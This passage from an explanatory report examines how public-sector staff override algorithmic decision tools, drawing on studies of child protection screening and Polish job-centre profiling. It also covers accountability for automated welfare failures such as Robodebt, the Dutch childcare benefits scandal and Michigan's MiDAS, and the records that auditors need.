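Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used data from the same county to study how overrides affected racial disparities. After they published in 2022, the county sent them corrected data and advised them to change which cases they excluded. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

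| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Screeners appear to have kept the tool from making the gap much wider. That is a real benefit, but a more limited one than the paper's title suggests, because the gap was still about as wide as it had been without the tool.

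The figure for the tool alone also depends on the assumption that the county would investigate every child whom the model labelled high risk, or 58% of all the children. Screeners investigated fewer. A county that automated the decision would probably have set a cut-off that left it with enough resources to investigate every child above it, and the gap might then have been different.

The accuracy results are much less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than screeners who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the screeners were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these figures show which was more accurate. The analysis measured accuracy against later events, such as a child's removal from home, that an investigation can help bring about. Screeners were also trying to judge something other than whether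 those events would happen, which Stapleton and colleagues compare to scoring a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

### A trial in which staff could ignore the tool

Both Allegheny studies analyse past decisions that were not part of an experiment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided each morning which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a machine-learning model that scored the risk of a child's removal from home. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

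Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group. The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores, so a manager who tracked only how often decisions matched the scores might have concluded that the tool was useless.

Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Notes from team discussions provide some support for this. With the tool available, workers mentioned siblings or custody arrangements 7% more often, and words about time, such as "new" or "prior", 6.5% more often. The children they chose not to investigate also came to slightly less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at telling who was safe, although that result is only marginally significant.

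The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how a rule based on the scores would have performed, and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the rule would have. The trial is fairly good evidence that a tool can help staff who keep their discretion, because the fall in injuries came from a direct comparison between randomly assigned groups. It is weaker evidence that removing that discretion would have made things worse.

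It also took place in favourable conditions, because the workers had information that the model lacked, in particular the caller's new allegation, and they discussed each case with colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairing helped mainly in tasks where people already outperformed the machine. A delegate who works alone and in a hurry, with the same answers as the tool, has less to add than those workers did.

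### Half a per cent in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a rule-based tool gave each answer to 24 questions between 0 and 8 points and added them up. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third. Women automatically got one point more than men.

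The profile strongly affected what help a person could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range, such as training or subsidised work, while those in the third, who at first made up about a third of the unemployed, got almost none. The government wanted to replace a system in which staff had picked people from broad target groups. Critics had complained that this system was opaque and varied from place to place, and that staff favoured people who would easily find work anyway.

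Counsellors could change the profile that the software proposed, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a ministry figure that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Many evidently knew how to override the tool, since 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

To override the software, a counsellor had to type a justification, and a warning on the screen said that every change was registered. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software couldn't fill in from existing records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

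The 0.58% is hard to read as approval. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues note in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted profiles even when they knew the profiles were wrong.

Counsellors still used a good deal of judgement, but before the software produced a result. The list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" for a homeless person instead. Counsellors didn't ask some questions because they thought they knew the answer. They also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the scoring. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile.

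This looks a lot like the input shaping that socio-technical theory predicts when a result is binding, although the Polish result was not formally binding. Part of it was guesswork under time pressure, and there are no comparable offices with an easier override, so we cannot tell whether staff there would have entered more honest answers. But an auditor who looked only at overrides would have found almost no human influence on the profiles, even though staff were influencing them in nearly every interview.

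The ministry's manual also allowed counsellors to override a profile if someone's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This could protect the budget from people who gamed the questions, but it would do little for a person whose real difficulty was missing from the list.

The Polish case also shows why a low override rate should not be blamed on the limits of human attention alone. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on these limits and neglected the setting in which staff work. The study, which examines the same Polish tool, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A counsellor with 234 clients could understand the risk of over-reliance and still accept the tool's profiles.

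### When only disagreement needs a reason

Britain's Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which immigration enforcement cases officials should act on. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported on training manuals and other documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the newspaper, an official who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing, while one who accepted it only had to click a button and confirm that other records were up to date. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based, not AI, and said that a person remained responsible for every decision.

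Asking staff to explain an override is sensible because they may think twice before overturning a correct result, and a reviewer can later check their reasoning. But when staff mistakenly accept the tool's result, they leave no reasoning to check. If the rule discourages good and bad overrides equally, the share of overrides that are right stays the same. The rule would help Office A, by reducing the damage from overrides, and hurt Office B, by leaving more of the tool's errors in place.

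Allegheny's screeners also faced an extra step, since they needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a mandatory label, but they still did so in about a third of cases. An extra step therefore does not always bring overrides close to zero. Caseload, available time and how supervisors use the explanations probably matter as much as the step itself.

### Overrides as a limited budget

Staff may also ration their overrides, because each one uses up money, housing or a manager's patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this mathematically. A caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of cases. In each case she sees how much good an override would do, and must either use one or save it for a later case.

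The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. In symbols, if *V*(*t*, *k*) is the total good she can expect with *t* cases and *k* overrides left, the threshold for the current case is

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

Suppose a staff member has two cases left and can override the tool only once. In half of all cases an override would do no good, and in the other half it would do 10 units of good on average. If she waits, she can expect to gain 5 units from the final case, so she should use the override now only if it would do at least 5 units of good.

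Doubling the stakes in every case would not change how often a staff member should override, because it doubles the value of waiting as well as the value of overriding now. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, the override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on its scale. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, she should save her overrides for those few cases. If the gains are all fairly similar, she has less reason to wait and should use her overrides early. Two offices with equally good staff and tools could therefore have quite different override rates at any given moment.

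Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Overrides shifted towards whichever type of place had recently become free, as the model predicts. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. This pattern fits people who spend a budget quickly, but staff rotas and the timing of new arrivals could also produce it.

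Pokharel and colleagues inferred the default rule from past placements, so the data don't show staff responding to a live tool, and the caseworkers may never have thought of these decisions as overrides. The model also doesn't define a good override. Its default gives the place to the household in greatest need, and an override gives it to one that would benefit more. A caseworker who does this well may still leave the most vulnerable family in a shelter, against her agency's policy.

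### Do people defer to machines in particular?

Many arguments for and against overrides depend on how prone staff are to automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. Staff may miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, or act on a false flag despite evidence against it. Earlier studies they cite found that people over-relied on automation more in complex tasks and under time pressure, and less when they expected to answer for their decisions. Much of this research took place in aircraft cockpits, hospitals and industrial control rooms.

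*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people making public decisions follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants saw a prediction alongside other information that pointed the opposite way. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, and this was also true of the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment.

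This result does not rule out excessive trust in machines, because the experiments tested only whether people defer more to a machine than to a person who gives the same advice. People who trust both too much would show no difference, and their errors would be just as harmful. A delegate who accepts level 3 without checking because a computer calculated it might have done the same if a senior colleague had recommended it.

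In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and any such effect may fade.

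If staff override this selectively, an agency could be fairly accurate overall and still treat some groups badly. Office B might correct nearly all of the tool's errors for applicants who resemble its staff and hardly any for other applicants. The rates for right and wrong results are therefore worth calculating separately for different groups where there are enough cases.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

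Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) is the most thorough critique of overrides as a safeguard. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

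Green objects that these policies assume people can reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone click "accept", and giving that person real discretion may not help much. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released. Explaining how a tool reached its result doesn't reliably fix this, and in some experiments it made people more willing to accept wrong results.

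The right to override can then make a bad tool look safe. An agency can claim that the tool is more accurate than its staff, but answer complaints about errors by saying that staff check every result. Green finds both claims in Austria, where the employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise but also described it as just a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the staff member who approved the result, even though they neither chose nor designed the tool.

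Green therefore argues that if officials don't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. If the tool leaves out something the decision requires, they should add it or, if they can't, not use the tool for that decision. Green proposes "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard instead of human oversight. Before adopting a tool for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that any planned human checks work. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

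Green also rejects making every result binding, and would accept human checks supported by evidence. Green mentions one promising check, asking staff for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's result.

Later evidence gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Green noted that Allegheny's screeners had caught many errors, but treated this as an exception. Grimon and Mills have since shown, in a real agency and with a much stronger research design, that children can be safer when workers consult a tool and remain free to disagree with it. Much of the research that Green relies on tested lay people or judges, often on predictions where they had little information that the algorithm lacked, whereas child protection workers had a caller's account and could discuss the case with each other.

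Prior approval also leaves a gap that an override could fill, because reviewers can't anticipate every case before launch. Mrs Hale's agency could add a question about relatives who are moving away, as Green would advise, but the next applicant's difficulty would be something else. A case that the designers overlooked has to go to somebody who can act on it. If the agency stopped using the tool every time this happened, it would lose the consistency it automated to get.

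Institutional oversight could also offer false assurance. A written justification may be no more of a safeguard than a click on "accept" if reviewers lack the time or expertise to challenge it. Approval also comes before most of the evidence exists. Allegheny's scores were wrong because of a fault in the live system, and Polish counsellors learned to work around the questions only once they were dealing with real people. An agency would need to measure overrides again after launch and report them to somebody who could withdraw the approval.

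## Who answers for an automated decision

Ben Green warned that when a decision tool goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who approved its result. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

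One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to two pilots who had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they steer. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors iced up and had begun to replace them.

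The pilots did make a fatal mistake, so they were not simply scapegoats. Elish objects that the blame was out of proportion to their control. Her evidence is accident reports and press coverage of a few disasters, which can't show how common crumple zones are.

The article also describes a case in which the operators were not publicly blamed. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. The press took up the story nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Benefits software also usually causes harm slowly, so front-line officials may escape public blame more often than pilots do.

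### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Elish summarises. One is that programmers may treat bugs as unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault. Another is that people may blame the computer, as if it had made a choice. A third is that companies may own software and profit from it while their licence terms deny liability for what it does.

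The remaining barrier, and the most important one in a public agency, is the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. Dennis Thompson used the phrase about government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), before Nissenbaum's article.

Suppose level 3 is wrong for Mrs Hale. A policy officer gave cooking two points, a committee dropped a question about family carers to shorten the form, a contractor wrote code to match, a manager approved the launch, and the delegate signed the letter. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that their part was reasonable and that someone else should have caught the problem.

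### Who knows, who can act and who answers

The people around Mrs Hale's tool hold different things:

| | What they know | What they can change | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | A summary and a savings target | The law, the budget, whether to use the tool at all | The whole programme, to parliament |
| Policy team | What the rules are meant to achieve | The points table, with approval | Their advice, to senior managers |
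| Vendor | How the code works | The code, if the agency orders and pays for it | The contract, to the agency |
| IT team | What the live system does | Faults and settings | Their work, to their managers |
| Delegate | The answers and the level | Little or nothing, if the result is binding | The decision, to a tribunal |
| Caseworker (the assessor) | Mrs Hale's life at home | The answers | Their accuracy, to the delegate |

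The gap between responsibility and control extends beyond the delegate. The minister could withdraw the tool at any time but will probably never hear of Mrs Hale. A statute that treats the computer's decision as an official's own fills in only the last column of the table.

In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) argue that people can bear responsibility only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question a system's decisions. By that test, the delegate is a poor candidate for responsibility. They also point out that staff who use such systems usually have no say in whether their employer adopts them. They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to build Vera, a digital tool that helps employers map these roles and find any "responsibility vacuum" when they introduce decision support.

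Such gaps can suit the people higher up. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm. A minister who says that the algorithm sets the level is describing the process correctly but leaving out that someone chose the algorithm.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's rule-based scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*.

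The Department of Human Services took a person's income from annual tax records and divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, which was often a whole year. It then compared the result with what the person had declared. But the Social Security Act based each fortnight's payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The software spreads the $13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have had $500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The department then raises a debt unless the student can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years ago.

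According to the 2023 Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, asking employers for details where necessary. The plan for the new scheme was 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to raise most debts by default. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

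Officials knew about the legal problem before the launch. In late 2014 lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which administered the Act, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, finds serious failings in both departments, because Human Services, which ran the system, concealed the problem and Social Services did not pursue it.

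#### What front-line staff reported

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her message: "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." A year later the secretary, the head of the department, told all staff that the method of assessing income had not changed. Taylor emailed her to explain that it had changed dramatically. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times. The Royal Commission later called her "absolutely correct", the Goulburn Post reported.

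Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, says that she objected in mid-2016 and that her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer, or leave the public service. She is now suing the Commonwealth over her treatment. The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

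Review was also a weak safeguard, because reviewers who didn't know how a debt arose could hardly tell whether it was right. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the Royal Commission that files no longer explained the debt and that staff got no training in reviewing averaged debts. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that the premise seemed "bizarre or magical" to him.

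This evidence only partly supports the prediction that staff stop reporting errors when they can't correct them. Taylor and Blake could not correct the method, and by their accounts both spoke up. But both later became known for speaking up, so they may not be typical. Anonymous staff told the Royal Commission that colleagues knew the debts were illegal, and Johnson (2023) reports that these staff still feared repercussions in 2023. Nobody counted the errors that staff noticed, so the share they reported is unknown.

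Silence was clearer among more senior officials. According to Mulgan, officials played down the poor response to the pilot because they sensed that their superiors, particularly one deputy secretary, did not want bad news. A deputy secretary reportedly screamed at a director not to put the scheme's risks in writing. Fear of a particular boss explains these officials' behaviour better than the prediction about a binding result, which doesn't fit because they had some power to change the tool, or at least direct access to people who did.

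The other half of the prediction, that errors would first come to light at review or appeal, also needs qualification. Tribunal members set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department applied each ruling only to the individual case and did not appeal. Tribunal decisions at that level were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore in other cases. Both staff and the tribunal had therefore told the department about the problem well before two court cases in 2019 forced a change.

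#### Who paid for it

Recipients bore the consequences first, and taxpayers then covered the refunds, cancelled debts and settlements. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A class action added about $112 million in compensation, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement worth another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

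Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that former secretary Kathryn Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times (The New Daily, 2024). Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers. Both had already left their posts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither faces prosecution, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial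 and the remaining evidence is too weak.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The Royal Commission had accused Morrison of allowing Cabinet to be misled, as the Goulburn Post reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed because his proposal was one of 51 in a single budget submission, his department had certified that it needed no legislation, and ministers only had time to work from summaries.

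The minister relied on the department's certificate, and the officials at Social Services who gave it relied on assurances from Human Services. This is a plausible account of how government works, and it is also a good example of the problem of many hands. One of the Social Services officials, Paul McBride, discovered in January 2017 that Human Services was using averaging after all. He told the Royal Commission it was "not his responsibility" to stop it, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023).

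The public did not blame compliance officers for the system's failures. The officers had little part in individual decisions once the system went online, and by 2023 a lengthy inquiry had shown who designed it. Recipients arguably bore the consequences of those failures, because they had to disprove the department's figures or pay.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a law allowing findings against former agency heads. Agencies may learn less from inquiries than one would hope, since another automated process went on cancelling Australian job seekers' benefits after 2022.

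### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or their marriages. The causes included a machine-learning model and a very harsh reading of the law.

From 2013 the model scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewing official received no information about why an application had scored so high. The official could in principle clear a parent, but someone who knows only that the score is high is likely to keep looking until they find a problem, such as a missing receipt.

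The authority demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents could not prove that they had paid all of their own share of the childcare costs, even when the unproven amount was small. A missing receipt could therefore ruin them financially. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

The model helped determine which families staff looked at, but it was only one cause of the harm. Many families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, and staff applied the repayment rule.

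Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, warned in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards families who used one such agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Like Taylor, she reported the problem without success. But we can learn little from her case about the officials who reviewed flagged files. Someone who doesn't know why a file was flagged can't easily notice that the flag was a mistake. The prediction concerns errors that staff notice but don't report, and here secrecy may have kept staff from noticing many errors at all.

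Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament did the most to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government resigned over it in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The state offered each victim at least €30,000. Public prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution and they saw no sufficient grounds to suspect individual officials.

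### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a rule-based system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly over time, in this case a calendar quarter. If the result conflicted with what someone had claimed, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. It treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

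The state's first review covered 22,427 findings of fraud that the software had made with no human involvement, and 93% were wrong. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) gives the results of a fuller review:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false findings. The lower rate in the second row is mildly encouraging, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, and their check was weak, since it left 44% of fraud findings wrong.

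Much less is known about what Michigan's staff noticed or reported. The agency had cut about a third of its workforce around the time it automated, and nobody reviewed most of the accusations before they went out. The prediction about staff reporting hardly applies to cases that no staff handled. As the other half of the prediction suggests, the errors came to light largely through appeals and through lawyers who saw the same pattern in one client after another, but there were few other ways they could have been found.

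Claimants went without wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. The state began refunding them, and reassigned the agency's director in 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. That year the state, rather than the companies that had built the software, agreed to pay a $20 million settlement.

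### Whether an algorithm draws the blame away

Politicians might adopt an algorithm partly because they expect it to take some of the blame. Experiments give them mixed encouragement.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could delegate a task that might harm others. Those who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated to another person. This is agency laundering on a small scale, with modest sums at stake rather than someone's pension.

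Other results suggest the opposite. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When both had made an error, people blamed the machine less than the human, which is close to what Elish would expect.

The two survey experiments most relevant to government are reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024). They asked representative American samples about a judge who had followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. On average, following the advice didn't reduce the blame placed on the judge, and rejecting it didn't increase it. Advice from an algorithm had about the same effect as advice from other sources.

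A judge is visible and clearly has the authority to decide, so the public knows whom to blame. A delegate whose name appears under a binding level is less visible, and the designer is less visible still. None of these experiments tested how people choose between blaming a minister, a vendor and a caseworker, which is the choice that matters after a scandal.

Staff may respond to the blame they expect, whether or not the public would blame them. This may be why Polish job counsellors left wrong profiles unchanged.

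### Can an agency be responsible when nobody in it is?

Adensamer and colleagues describe the problem of many hands as usually one where a group is responsible but nobody can divide that responsibility among its members. One answer is to hold the organisation itself responsible, in which case the responsibility perhaps doesn't need to be divided.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can reach conclusions that differ from those of its members. Suppose three senior officials will launch Mrs Hale's tool only if it is accurate, lawful and open to correction by staff, and they vote on each condition separately.

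| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Open to correction? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agency, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an agency launches a tool even though each of its three officials thinks it should not. If the tool then harms people, it seems odd to say that any one of the officials chose to launch it, and also odd to say that nobody is responsible. The agency had the evidence, the authority and a procedure for deciding, so the decision can be the agency's own.

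If the agency answers for the decision, Mrs Hale can seek a remedy without first finding out which of thirty people made the mistake. The agency can also still owe her an answer after the designer has retired.

The objection to holding the agency responsible is that everyone inside can then hide behind it. An agency can't feel shame or go to prison, and any compensation comes from the public. Thompson argued in 1980 that officials remain personally responsible for what they contributed, even when many others contributed too. Otherwise, involving more people in a bad decision would make each of them less accountable.

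The example partly supports Thompson. Each of the three officials could see the result of the vote and could have said that the group was about to do something all three opposed. An official who kept quiet is responsible for that silence, though perhaps not for the whole disaster.

Robodebt supports both positions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed the scheme partly on ignorance of social security law in the branch that designed it, an unrealistic timetable and the lack of independent legal advice. It distinguished this "serious maladministration" from corruption, and most of the maladministration is better understood as the agency's failure than as any one person's crime. But Withnell and Wilson deceived people, and the agency's responsibility does not excuse them or the managers who had Taylor's emails.

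Agency and individual responsibility therefore conflict less than the objection suggests. The agency should repay the student and Mrs Hale regardless of who was at fault, and individuals should answer for what they knew, what they could have changed and what they hid. Holding individuals to account requires establishing who knew what and when, which is hard in a department where a deputy secretary tells people not to write things down.

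## Why audits miss errors in automated decisions

Auditors use an agency's records to check whether its decisions were lawful, but they can miss unlawful decisions even when nobody is hiding anything. Between April 2022 and July 2024, two Australian agencies used a rule-based system that unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers. Both agencies had quality checks, but these did not find the problem.

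### What an auditor has to reconstruct

An auditor who reviews Mrs Hale's file two years after her letter went out would need seven things to judge whether level 3 was lawful.

| What the auditor needs | In Mrs Hale's file | The risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The law in force that day | The section of the statute, with its start date | The auditor applies today's law to an old decision |
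| The version of the rules | The points table and software release that ran | Nobody can tell a fault from a rule that has since changed |
| The inputs and their source | Each answer, and whether the assessor saw it, heard it or copied it | A guess looks the same as an observation |
| The output | Level 3, with the points behind it | Nobody can redo the sum |
| What staff did | What the delegate saw, what she could change and what she changed | A click looks like a judgement |
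| The reasons | Why level 3 and not level 4, if the law allowed a choice | Nobody knows whether she considered the choice |
| The notice | The letter as sent, with its date and review rights | Mrs Hale may have missed a deadline she never heard of |

Most software logs its own output, so an agency can easily collect millions of entries such as "14 March, 10:42, level 3, approved". An entry like this shows that the tool ran and someone accepted the result, but not whether the law allowed another level that day or whether the delegate knew it did.

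Agencies need separate records of the law and the coded rules. An agency that treats its rules as the law will keep careful copies of the rules and believe it has recorded both. But the rules are someone's translation of the law, and a reviewer can find errors in that translation only by comparing the two.

An auditor can check a decision made with a points table by using the table that applied that month, but checking a learned model's decision requires the exact version of the model that produced it, because retraining changes the weights.

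### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a way to decide what to record. Under its definition, a system is reviewable if its records let an outsider assess the whole process, from the decision to buy or build the system to the consequences for the people affected.

Cobbe and colleagues draw on English administrative law to argue that courts can often review an automated decision without an explanation of the model's inner workings. A judge reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the right person decided, on the relevant facts, without bias and without leaving the decision to someone else, rather than whether the outcome was right. Courts have long done this without being able to see inside an official's head.

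The framework has four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers why the agency wanted the tool, what risks it assessed and what it agreed with suppliers.
- **Model building** covers the choice of data, the training and the tests.
- **Decision-making** covers how the agency set the tool up, how staff used it and what followed.
- **Investigation** covers earlier audits and what the agency disclosed to outsiders.

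Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about machine learning but think the approach could work for other algorithmic systems. For Mrs Hale's points table, the second stage would include the minutes of the meeting that gave cooking two points.

The commissioning stage matters most for the Australian case, because problems often start outside the software. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who run a system don't think to record how the organisation made its choices. For example, a policy officer who settles the meaning of a rule by phone may see no reason to write a note.

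They also insist that records of use show what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. If the manual says that delegates read the assessor's notes, an auditor needs to know whether Mrs Hale's delegate opened them.

Recording everything would produce large logs that are expensive, hard to search and dangerous if they leak. Mrs Hale's file, for example, describes her memory and her bladder. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will examine it. But the agency has to decide in advance what is relevant, and it may leave out a choice it doesn't realise matters, which is the problem the framework is supposed to solve. The proposal is sensible, but the paper reports no trial in a working agency, so there is no evidence of how many errors it would catch.

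### When "must" became "may"

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Private employment service providers set most people's tasks and record demerits against those who miss them. Someone who collects enough demerits can enter the "penalty zone", where officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, investigate each further failure. The first costs one week's payment and the second two. On the third, the payment stops, and the person goes four weeks without it and has to apply again.

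The law on that third penalty changed on 8 April 2022. Until then, the decision-maker had to impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in the law. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

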